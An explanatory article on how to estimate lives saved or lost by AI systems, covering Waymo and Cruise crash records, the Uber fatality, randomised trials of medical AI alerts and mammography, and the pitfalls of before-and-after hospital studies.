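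*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers another 78 crashes, up to March 2026. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them and in some other way in 24. Two involved no contact with the Waymo, and fault was mixed or unclear in the other four, including the Santa Monica crash.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars seldom run into people or vehicles through an obvious error. It is weaker evidence about whether a human driver would have avoided the same crashes. One Waymo stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed, and another car hit the Waymo. The driver behind may be legally at fault, but the crash would not have happened if the Waymo had kept going. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the newsletter that one could ask whether a Waymo had stopped in a lawful place, or whether a taxi would have stopped there. The second question is closer to what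 would have happened with a human driver.

The share of Waymo's crashes that were someone else's fault also doesn't measure how often its cars crash. If other drivers started hitting them twice as often, both that share and the crash rate would rise.

### Crashes outside the comparison, and deaths inside it

In one of the two crashes without contact, in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. It stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Two buses and two cars got around it, according to Waymo's report, which Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces. After two minutes and 18 seconds, an SUV pulled out to pass the Waymo and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. Two people in it complained of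 back pain.

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves this crash out for two reasons. It covers only surface streets, and its *contact rule* counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo that was in traffic rather than legally parked. On its safety page, Waymo says its analysis includes the risk from cars that stop unexpectedly in the road. The analysis does include crashes in which another vehicle hits the stopped car, but it leaves out those in which two other vehicles collide while trying to get round it.

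The known no-contact crashes are too few to change the overall result much. Two of the 78 crashes had no contact, and adding crashes in the same proportion to Waymo's 183 injury crashes would lower the 82% reduction by less than half a percentage point. But there may be others, because an operator may never learn of a crash that happened behind one of its cars. The effect on deaths could also be larger than the effect on injury crashes, because the fall could easily have killed the people in the pickup and Waymo's whole record contains only three crashes classed as serious or fatal.

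Deaths counted under the contact rule can also include some that the Waymo did little to cause. In September 2025 a Waymo was pulling into a parking lot in Tempe, Arizona, when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The collision threw the rider in front of another car, according to Understanding AI, and the rider died in hospital. Waymo's published rates imply only one serious or fatal crash in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so that crash is presumably this one.

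Waymo also rates each crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence. In July 2026 a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, then crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously hurt before the car hit the Waymo. If the police report confirms the severity, the crash will count as Waymo's first serious one in Los Angeles.

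Two weeks later, a man in Dallas died after another vehicle threw him into a Waymo. His death would count in the same way, but the published comparison does not yet include Dallas. The US 101 crash is also missing from the figures, partly because of how it happened.

These deaths should stay in Waymo's record even though somebody else was at fault. The human baseline includes drivers involved in crashes that somebody else caused, so removing such cases only from Waymo's record would make it look safer than it is. Counting deaths regardless of fault is fair for estimating a rate, but deciding which deaths the software caused requires examining each case separately.

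### Cruise, Uber and the weight of one death

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but ended up on top of her, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and was designed to pull over after one. An attentive human would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking, so the software was responsible for the dragging, though the human driver caused the first injury.

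Cruise recalled the software the next month. It estimated that, without the fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious crash about once every 4.7 million miles, so this fault alone could have added between about 5% and nearly half of the human rate. Investigators could explain the crash in detail, but with only one event, Cruise could estimate how often similar crashes would happen only to within a factor of ten.

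Staying put can also be the wrong response. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, got out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car. Understanding AI speculates that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of the Cruise accident. The Scottsdale case shows why engineers need to study such accidents even when they are too rare to affect the crash rate.

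Case studies also depend on honest reporting. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given federal investigators a false report, which did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. Anyone who used that report to classify the crash by fault would have missed a crucial fact.

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car occurred in March 2018, when an Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

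Few deaths can be attributed to a system and the people supervising it as confidently as Herzberg's. The investigation found that the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. It also included simulations by Volvo, which made the car, of the factory braking system with 20 variations in how Herzberg moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

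Uber had driven roughly 3 million miles in self-driving mode by then. One death in 3 million miles is a rate of 333 deaths per billion miles, about 30 times the rate of 10.9 for human drivers. Before the crash, the same calculation would have given zero. Neither figure is a sensible estimate, because the 95% confidence interval after the death runs from about 8 to 1,860 per billion.

A Bayesian calculation shows how much one death should change an observer's beliefs about the safety of self-driving cars. Suppose the observer initially thinks it equally likely that the cars are as safe as human drivers or ten times as deadly.

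| Record | Chance of this record if as safe as humans | Chance if ten times as deadly | Observer's new probability of "ten times as deadly" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million miles, no deaths | 97% | 72% | 43% |
| 3 million miles, one death | 3% | 24% | 88% |
| 271.3 million miles, one death | 15% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

With so few miles, a clean record hardly changes the observer's mind, but a death changes it a lot. Over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo has driven, a single death would be strong evidence against the higher rate. The NTSB's finding about pedestrians outside crosswalks would reveal a dangerous gap in the software whether Uber had driven 3 million miles or 300 million.

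The death rate is also misleading because people calculate it for the company that has just had a death. If ten companies had each driven 3 million miles with cars as safe as human drivers, there would have been a 28% chance of at least one death among them. A company with one death would have appeared 30 times as deadly as human drivers, while the other nine would have had no deaths.

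## Randomised trials of medical AI

Hospitals can randomly assign which patients' doctors see an AI system's output. This brings them much closer to observing what would have happened without the system than a crash reconstruction, which has to simulate the human driver the AI replaced.

### How chance supplies the comparison

Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, describe an easy way to randomise patients. Their hospital in Taiwan gives every patient a seven-digit record number. Before the trial, the researchers randomly divided all possible numbers into two halves. The software read the heart traces of patients in both halves but alerted doctors only about patients in one.

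Nobody's opinion of how ill a patient looked could influence which group the patient joined. The 6,840 patients in the alert group and the 6,791 in the *control group* had the same average age, the same proportion of men and similar rates of diabetes and heart disease. Apart from chance, they should also have been alike in everything that nobody recorded. The control group's death rate is therefore a fair estimate of what the alert group's would have been without alerts. Nobody has to choose a human baseline, since both groups were in the same hospital in the same months. The difference between the groups' death rates is also a net figure, since it includes any deaths that the alerts caused.

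When a trial randomises individual patients, doctors can use what they learn from the alerts to help their control patients too, which makes the trial understate the effect. A trial can also overstate the effect. Suppose alerts prevent 20 deaths in one group by getting those patients into intensive care, but the beds come from control patients, 10 more of whom die. The trial would record a difference of 30 deaths when the system had saved a net 10 lives.

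Randomising doctors or wards reduces the first problem, though patients on different wards of one hospital still compete for the same intensive care beds. But the trial then compares a few dozen wards rather than thousands of patients, so chance can easily leave the two groups unequal. Patients also move between wards, so the same person may be treated with the system one day and without it the next.

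### Heart traces and deaths within 90 days

The best-known trial to measure deaths is Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*. It tested software that reads an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at two Taiwanese hospitals, and it randomised patients individually. Doctors of patients in the alert group received the software's report, with a warning if the risk score was higher than that of 95% of a reference population. About a tenth of patients in the emergency department and on the wards scored that high.

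Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The hazard ratio, which is roughly the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). The difference of 0.7 percentage points means one fewer death for every 143 patients whose doctors have the system, a figure called the *number needed to treat*. That number would be about 80 if the true hazard ratio were 0.70 and about 2,300 if it were 0.99.

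The benefit is probably real but smaller than it looks. The trial had about 8,000 patients in each group, short of the 12,150 needed for 80% power, and chance tends to exaggerate the statistically significant results of small trials.

Nearly all the gain was among patients whose traces the software had classed as high-risk, where the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). The cardiologist Eric Topol put the absolute gain in this group at 7 lives per 100 patients. That fits the overall result, because 7 per 100 in a tenth of the patients is 0.7 per 100 in all of them. It also implies that about 23% of the high-risk patients in the control arm died, so the software had identified a very sick group. The concentration of the gain among these patients is reassuring, since a chance imbalance between the trial arms would be just as likely to appear among patients who never triggered a warning.

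It is less clear how the alerts saved people. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, and Topol thinks the warnings typically led to a transfer and closer attention. Deaths from heart disease fell from 2.4% to 0.2% of high-risk patients, but that reduction is too large to take at face value. With roughly 800 such patients in each group, it amounts to one or two deaths instead of about 19, and its confidence interval runs from 44% to 99%. Heart disease also accounts for less than a third of the 7-point fall in overall mortality. Closer monitoring of very sick people seems a better explanation than any specific heart treatment. If so, the result depends on having spare intensive care beds, and some of the benefit may have come from diverting care away from control patients.

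Lin, Liu and colleagues declare that thirteen of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system use the software. That is a good reason for an independent repeat of the trial, but none seems to have appeared. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, includes no other randomised trial with a mortality benefit as its primary outcome.

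The closest trial to a repeat is by Tsai and colleagues, from the same research group. Their alert warned of a weakly pumping heart rather than a risk of death. Doctors newly diagnosed the condition in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the control group, but 4.3% and 4.5% died within 30 days, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.17). The trial shows that better diagnosis need not quickly reduce deaths, even with the same kind of software in the same hospital system. It doesn't refute the earlier result, because the alert was different and treatment for a weak heart may take longer than a month to save lives.

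### A warning system built on nursing records

Nurses who are worried about a patient check on them more often and write more notes. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested software that looks for this pattern in the records (*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, 2024). Every hour it shows the whole care team a green, yellow or red risk score for each patient. Rossetti describes the aim as "making nurses' expert instincts visible to the entire care team" (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

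The researchers randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, half to the system and half to usual care. Among about 60,900 admissions, they counted 181 deaths with the system (0.55%) and 265 without it (0.95%). NEJM Clinician gives the number needed to treat as 250. The adjusted hazard ratio was 0.64, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.78, so the result is much less likely to be due to chance than the Taiwanese trial's.

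The size of the benefit is harder to estimate, partly because the usual-care group happened to get 12 intensive care units and the AI group only 9. People die more often in intensive care, so the raw death rates of 0.55% with the system and 0.95% with usual care overstate the benefit. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted the hazard ratio for this, and applying that ratio to the 0.95% rate raises the number needed to treat from 250 to about 295.

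A more serious problem is that the analysis followed each patient only until the first bad event, which could be death, sepsis, cardiac arrest or an unexpected transfer to intensive care. If a patient went to intensive care unexpectedly and died there a week later, the analysis recorded the transfer but not the death. The system made such transfers 25% more likely. The adjusted ratios imply about 100 fewer deaths with the system than expected and about 100 more transfers. If a quarter of those extra patients later died in hospital, the saving would fall from about 100 lives to about 75.

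The analysis also left out patients who had an order not to resuscitate before any bad event occurred. If a red score sometimes prompted doctors to discuss such an order with a dying patient, that patient's death would be left out of the system's record, while a similar death under usual care would still be counted. Readers cannot tell from the published counts whether this happened often. The Taiwanese trial avoided both problems by counting every death within a fixed period.

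Patients' moves between wards make the comparison even less clear. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, so a patient might benefit from an early warning on one ward and then die in a usual-care unit, or the reverse. This probably hides some of the system's benefit, because patients in the usual-care group had often been exposed to it to some extent.

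### Accurate alerts that saved nobody

These two trials are unusual. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten randomised trials, five of AI and five of other decision-support software, with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight improved some aspect of care, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was deteriorating, but only two reported fewer deaths. One of these two tested a sepsis prediction model. The other tested a machine-learning early-warning system and, judging by its description, is probably the nursing-record trial. Most of the remaining trials had no consistent effect on how patients fared.

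Many of the trials that found no mortality benefit were probably too small to detect one, so they do not show that the software is useless. But even an accurate system can fail to help. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration in Patients* (2013) tested software that notified a nurse when a ward patient seemed to be getting worse. Of the patients it identified, 10.4% died, compared with 1.2% of the others, so it was clearly identifying patients at higher risk. Yet the identified patients whose nurses received the alert were as likely to die as those whose nurses did not. An alert saves a life only if staff can respond with something useful that they would not have done anyway.

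The tally will change as more trial results appear. Munoz and colleagues searched up to November 2025, too early to include Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2026), *A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration*. The trial's protocol describes a visual display of a patient's risk of imminent deterioration, calculated continuously from bedside heart monitors (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*).

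A group in South Korea has published plans for a trial of software that predicts cardiac arrest on general wards (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*). It will use a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every cluster starts without the system and the clusters switch to it in random order. Hospitals like this design because every cluster eventually gets the software. But most of the data with the software come from later months, so researchers have to separate its effect from other changes over time.

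Trials in heart medicine also mostly measure steps in care. Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, reviewed 31 of them and judged only seven to be at low risk of bias. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, which was usually something like a faster or more frequent diagnosis. A Taiwanese trial of heart-attack alerts, summarised in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, cut the median time from arrival to treatment of the blocked artery from 96 to 82 minutes in the emergency department. Faster treatment of heart attacks saves lives, so this surrogate is better than most, but other studies would be needed to estimate how many lives those 14 minutes save.

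### More cancers found, and what that says about deaths

The Swedish MASAI trial, the largest test of AI in cancer screening, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the European standard, or with the help of AI. In the AI group, the software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. This cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

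*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results. The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening is due. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (ecancer, 2026) gives the counts.

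| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers over two years | 420 | 355 |

Interval cancers are a better surrogate for deaths than cancers found at screening, because screening missed them, they later became apparent, and they are often more aggressive. ecancer reports a 12% reduction, but the ratio of 0.88 has a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to check whether AI-supported reading was more than 20% worse, and the top of the interval only just rules that out. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of more aggressive types (43 against 59), but each of these differences is small enough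 to be due to chance.

The extra cancers found at screening are harder to interpret. If the AI had only caught cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years, both groups would have ended up with about the same total. But the AI group had 76 more cancers at screening and only 11 fewer afterwards, so it had 65 more in total. A few of these may be due to chance. The rest either would have appeared more than two years later, in which case finding them early may save lives, or would never have caused any trouble.

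Finding a cancer that was not going to kill a woman is called *overdiagnosis*. It cannot save her life, and it exposes her to the risks of surgery, radiation or drugs. Estimates of how common it is in breast screening range from about 10% to more than 50% of cancers, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Doctors cannot tell which individual cancers are overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly all of them.

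Overdiagnosis also inflates *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that screening finds. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group. If all 65 unexplained cancers were overdiagnosed, excluding them would lower the AI group's sensitivity to 76.9% (273 of 355 cancers), and more than half of the apparent improvement would disappear.

A panel of experts writing in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* thinks finding the extra cancers was a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Invasive cancers are more likely to matter than cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which made up 22 of the 41 extra cancers in the trial's interim analysis. But slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm also tend to be small and not to have spread, so the panel's evidence fits both explanations. The next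 rounds of screening should help to tell the two apart, because if the AI found cancers early, the AI group should have fewer left to find.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* points out that no trial of AI in mammography has yet reported results on deaths. Any effect is likely to be modest, because screening as a whole reduces breast cancer deaths by about 20% to 30% and AI changes only how radiologists read the scans. At most, the trial supports the conclusion that AI-supported reading is probably about as safe as reading by two radiologists and takes much less of their time.

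### Language models in the clinic

The largest trial so far of a language model in everyday primary care took place in 2025 at 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. As an officer filled in a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o read it and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The researchers randomised 103 officers to work with or without this help.

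The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency referrals, missed diagnoses and death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the control group, but after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The reversal probably comes from uneven numbers at the clinics. One contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The trial randomised 103 officers rather than 9,347 individual patients, so chance can produce imbalances like these, and the conclusion then depends on the statistical model.

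The trial provides almost no evidence about lives saved, because only six patients died across both groups. Reviewers attributed none of the deaths to the AI. At that death rate, a trial would need about 73,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths, even without allowing for clustering. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and decided not to extend the trial.

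The trial suggests why a capable model may have little effect on patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had shown a red signal and rated its advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in another 573. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Officers with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly fare better over two weeks.

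Other trials are further from measuring deaths. One described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* involved no patients. It gave 50 doctors written cases, with or without a language model, and their median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with the model and 74% without it.

### Rare harms, other hospitals and later versions

Suppose an error in the Taiwanese heart-trace software killed one patient in 10,000. Among the 8,000 or so patients in the alert group, it would cause less than one death on average, which would be hard to detect among nearly 290 others. Those deaths would barely change the net benefit of a system that really prevents 70 deaths per 10,000 patients. They would matter much more for software like the Kenyan assistant, which may prevent few if any deaths.

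A trial result may also not hold at another hospital. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* describes a model that predicts death from heart traces. The model correctly left 75.8% of survivors unflagged at the hospital where it was developed, but only 32.8% in UK Biobank, a large British health database. That means it raised false alarms for about two thirds of the survivors in UK Biobank. A hospital that adopted such a model with its original threshold would probably overwhelm its staff with warnings.

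Software also changes after a trial ends. MASAI used version 1.7 of its mammography program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with the newer 2.1 on the same kind of Norwegian screening data. Version 2.1 gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to only 44.5% of interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings), compared with 45.0% for version 1.7. The newer version agreed more often with radiologists about cancers they had already caught, but was no better at finding the ones they had missed. An update can therefore improve a headline accuracy figure and still have little effect on deaths.

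Finally, staff may stop using a system. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised British general practices with more than 1.5 million patients. Half the practices received stethoscopes with AI that checks for heart failure and two other heart conditions. Patients whom doctors examined with the device were 2.33 times more likely to be diagnosed with heart failure within a year, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. But doctors chose whom to examine, presumably people they already suspected of having heart trouble.

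The randomised comparison covers all the patients at each practice, whether or not a doctor used the stethoscope on them. The ratio for new heart failure diagnoses was 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 1.02), and the statistics blog StatsChat (2026) interpreted this as no good evidence of a benefit. After 12 months, 70% of the practices with the stethoscopes had stopped using them or rarely used them.

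## Before-and-after studies in hospitals

Most hospitals that install AI software switch it on for every patient, without randomising, and later compare the death rate with the rate from before. The earlier rate serves as an estimate of what would have happened without the system, so the comparison is fair only if nothing else changed.

### Eleven hospitals in New Jersey

The New Jersey study of the Epic Deterioration Index, published in *NEJM AI* in July 2026, is a before-and-after comparison. Thomas Nahass, Joseph Hanna and their colleagues studied 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals, where high risk meant a score above 60, the level that sets off an alert. The death rate among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. In its account of the study, RWJBarnabas Health mentions no wards or hospitals that went without the system in the later period, so the earlier patients appear to be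 the only comparison group.

In the raw figures, the odds of death fell by 24%. After adjusting for recorded differences between the earlier and later patients, the researchers put the fall at 18%. That would lower the original death rate of 23.1% to 19.8%, a drop of about 3.3 percentage points rather than 4.5. Roughly a quarter of the raw improvement was therefore due to the later patients being less ill, according to their records.

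Even a 3.3-point drop in mortality is hard to explain by the alerts alone. Rapid response teams saw high-risk patients in 37.5% of hospital stays after the rollout, up from 25.3%. If patients in the extra 12.2% of stays had the average death rate of 23.1%, saving all of them would lower mortality by only 2.8 points. The extra patients may have been sicker than average, and the teams may have reached other patients sooner. Something besides the visits may also have changed.

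Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, wrote that the study "proved" that linking the score to the teams' phones lowered mortality. A before-and-after comparison can't prove that, because deaths can fall for other reasons.

### Falls that the software did not cause

Hospital mortality may already be falling when an AI system is introduced. Suppose the death rate among high-risk patients drops by one percentage point a year as treatment improves, from 24% to 23%, 22% and 21%. If a hospital switches on software that has no effect halfway through, its death rate will average 23.5% over the two years before and 21.5% over the two years after, so the software will appear to have cut mortality by two points.

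The mix of patients can also change. Biesack (2026), in *Beyond the Alert*, reports that cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, more than tripled in Massachusetts hospitals in a decade, and asks how much such increases reflect sicker patients rather than new ways of documenting them. If hospitals start labelling milder cases as sepsis, the death rate per case falls even if no more patients survive.

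Warning software can lower the death rate among flagged patients without saving anyone. Suppose it flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 die. After the rollout, nurses record vital signs more often, and the software flags another 250 patients with brief abnormalities that would have gone unnoticed. Ten of them die, as they would have anyway. The death rate among flagged patients falls from 20% to 16.8% (210 in 1,250). Counting deaths among everyone admitted avoids the problem, since the score doesn't affect who is admitted. The New Jersey result covers only patients with high scores, so this problem could affect it.

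Hospitals often improve staffing when they introduce the software. Suppose the alerts prevent 10 deaths per 1,000 patients and a new night team prevents another 20. Deaths fall by 30 per 1,000, and the software accounts for a third of that. Andy Anderson, a co-author of the New Jersey study, told Southwick (*Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, 2026) that the group had standardised its response teams and made sure a full team was available at all hours. The score may be easier to replace than the teams. Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared warning scores on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system and found that NEWS, a simple points score based on vital signs, predicted deterioration better than Epic's index.

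*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose a hospital has a long-run death rate of 20% among 500 high-risk patients a year. Chance alone will push the rate to 23% or more about one year in 20. If managers buy the software after such a year, they should expect the rate to fall by at least three points even if the software does nothing. This is probably a small problem in New Jersey, where the group put the system into all 11 hospitals as a general policy rather than in response to one bad year.

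### Subtracting the change on other wards

If some wards in the same hospital did not get the software, researchers can use the change on those wards to estimate what would have happened on the other wards without it. Subtracting that change from the change on the wards that got the software is called *difference-in-differences*. The numbers below are invented, with 2,000 patients in each cell.

| | Death rate before | Death rate after | Fall |
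|---|---|---|---|
| Wards with alerts | 20.0% | 15.5% | 4.5 points |
| Comparison wards | 18.0% | 15.0% | 3.0 points |
| Difference | | | 1.5 points |

Deaths on the alert wards fell by 90. If those wards had followed the same trend as the others, deaths would have fallen by 60 anyway, which leaves 30 lives saved.

The subtraction also adds uncertainty, because chance affects all four death rates. The 95% confidence interval for the raw fall runs from 2.1 to 6.9 points, while the interval for the 1.5-point difference runs from a fall of 4.8 to a rise of 1.8. The result also depends on whether the alert wards would have matched the comparison wards' fall in percentage points or in proportion. The comparison wards' death rate fell by a sixth. If the alert wards' rate would also have fallen by a sixth, it would have dropped to 16.7%, leaving an effect of 1.2 points.

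A study in Toronto shows the same pattern with real patients. CHARTWatch, a program developed at Unity Health Toronto, warns staff on a general medicine unit when a patient is likely to die or need intensive care. The University of Toronto reported the result in *AI tool reduces risk of unexpected hospital deaths by 26 per cent*. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared 4,023 admissions after the launch with 9,626 before it. The rate of deaths in hospital, excluding those of patients receiving palliative care, fell from 2.1% to 1.6%. The adjusted relative risk was 0.74, with a confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.00, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 45% to zero.

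Over the same period, deaths on the heart, lung and kidney wards, which had no alerts, fell from 2.1% to 1.9%. The difference-in-differences analysis gave a relative risk of 0.79 with an interval from 0.50 to 1.24. This lowers the best estimate of the reduction in deaths from 26% to 21%, but the data are also compatible with the system halving deaths or raising them by about a quarter.

Verma and colleagues worked out which patients the software would have flagged in the earlier period and on the comparison wards. Among flagged patients on the general medicine unit, the death rate fell from 10.3% to 7.1%, while on the other wards it barely changed, from 10.6% to 10.4%. This makes a real effect more believable, because the alerts should affect flagged patients on the unit that received them. However, this result too could be due to chance.

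But the software flagged 17% of admissions before the launch (1,656 patients) and 12% after it (482 patients). An alert can hardly prevent the deterioration that triggers it, so the later patients were probably healthier on arrival, or their records had changed. The researchers weighted the two groups to make them similar, but could do so only for characteristics in the records.

The later period also ran from November 2020 to June 2022, during the pandemic. Verma and colleagues left out patients with COVID-19 or influenza, but the pandemic may still have changed who came to hospital for other reasons. It probably also affected a lung ward differently from a general one. Difference-in-differences works only if both sets of wards would have changed alike without the system. Researchers can check whether outcomes on the wards moved together before the launch, but that is weak evidence that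 the later pandemic affected them alike.

Emergency physicians on the SGEM (2024), a podcast that appraises new studies, calculated that reclassifying seven patients would make the main result lose statistical significance. That small number matters because the outcome excludes palliative patients, so alerts that led to earlier palliative care would remove deaths from the count, as orders not to resuscitate may have done in the nursing-record trial. The physicians also point out that several of the researchers co-invented CHARTWatch and may acquire a stake in the company that bought it.

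### Trends, staggered starts and thresholds

Without comparison wards, researchers can use an *interrupted time series*. They plot the outcome month by month, extend the pre-launch trend past the launch, and check whether the later months fall below it. For the hospital whose mortality was falling by a point a year, this method would correctly find no effect.

Wang (2026), in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, shows how much more a study can reveal by tracking results over time than by comparing two averages. The study followed prescribing errors for 46 months at a Chinese hospital whose software, which was not AI, began to offer safer doses and routes by default. Errors in the route of administration, such as giving a drug by mouth instead of by injection, immediately fell by 46%. They then rose by about 5% a month relative to the earlier trend, which would cancel the gain in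 about a year. After Wang adjusted for the seasons, the rise was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. Hospital deaths are also seasonal, so a study that compares one winter with the following summer is likely to find fewer deaths even if the software has no effect.

An interrupted time series accounts well for a steady trend, and with enough months of data it can also show that a hospital bought its software after an unusually bad period. It can't separate the software's effect from that of a response team that started in the same month.

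A staggered rollout helps separate the software's effect from changes that affect every hospital at once. If one hospital starts in January and another in July, a fall in deaths caused by the software should appear at a different time in each, while a new national treatment guideline would affect both together. The New Jersey group piloted the system at its university hospital and then extended it rapidly to the other ten, which Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, describes as a mixture of academic and community hospitals. A faster rollout leaves less time in which some hospitals have the system and others don't yet. If managers start with the hospital that has just had its worst year, regression to the mean becomes a problem again, so the stepped-wedge trials randomise the order.

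Staggering the rollout doesn't separate the software's effect from the effects of training and staffing either, if each hospital gets all of them on the same day. To separate them, some hospitals would have to set up the response teams first and add the alerts later.

Another method, *regression discontinuity*, compares patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. Of all these designs, it comes closest to isolating the effect of the alert itself. A patient whose score peaks at 61 is much like one whose score peaks at 59, and both have the same nurses and response team, but only the first triggers an alert. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) describes a Stanford study that used this method with the same Epic index and found that the alerts led to fewer escalations of care. However, escalations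 are only a surrogate for deaths, and the result applies to patients near the threshold rather than to the sickest, whom staff may notice anyway.

### Patients whose alerts got a quick answer

Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) to detect sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* summarises a study of the system across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not.

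Here everyone had the software, and the comparison is between quick and slow responses to its alerts. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, staff entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, and for 73% within three hours. The 27% that staff did not evaluate within three hours were probably not a random sample. A doctor may hesitate because a patient has several illnesses and confusing signs, and such patients are more likely to die however fast the doctor acts.

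Suppose clinicians answer an alert quickly for 700 patients and slowly for 300. Simple cases have a 10% chance of dying and complicated cases 30%, however quickly the alert is answered. If 20% of the quick group and 35% of the slow group are complicated, 14% of the quick group die and 17% of the slow group. The death rates differ by three points, almost the size of the TREWS result, even though the alert has no effect.

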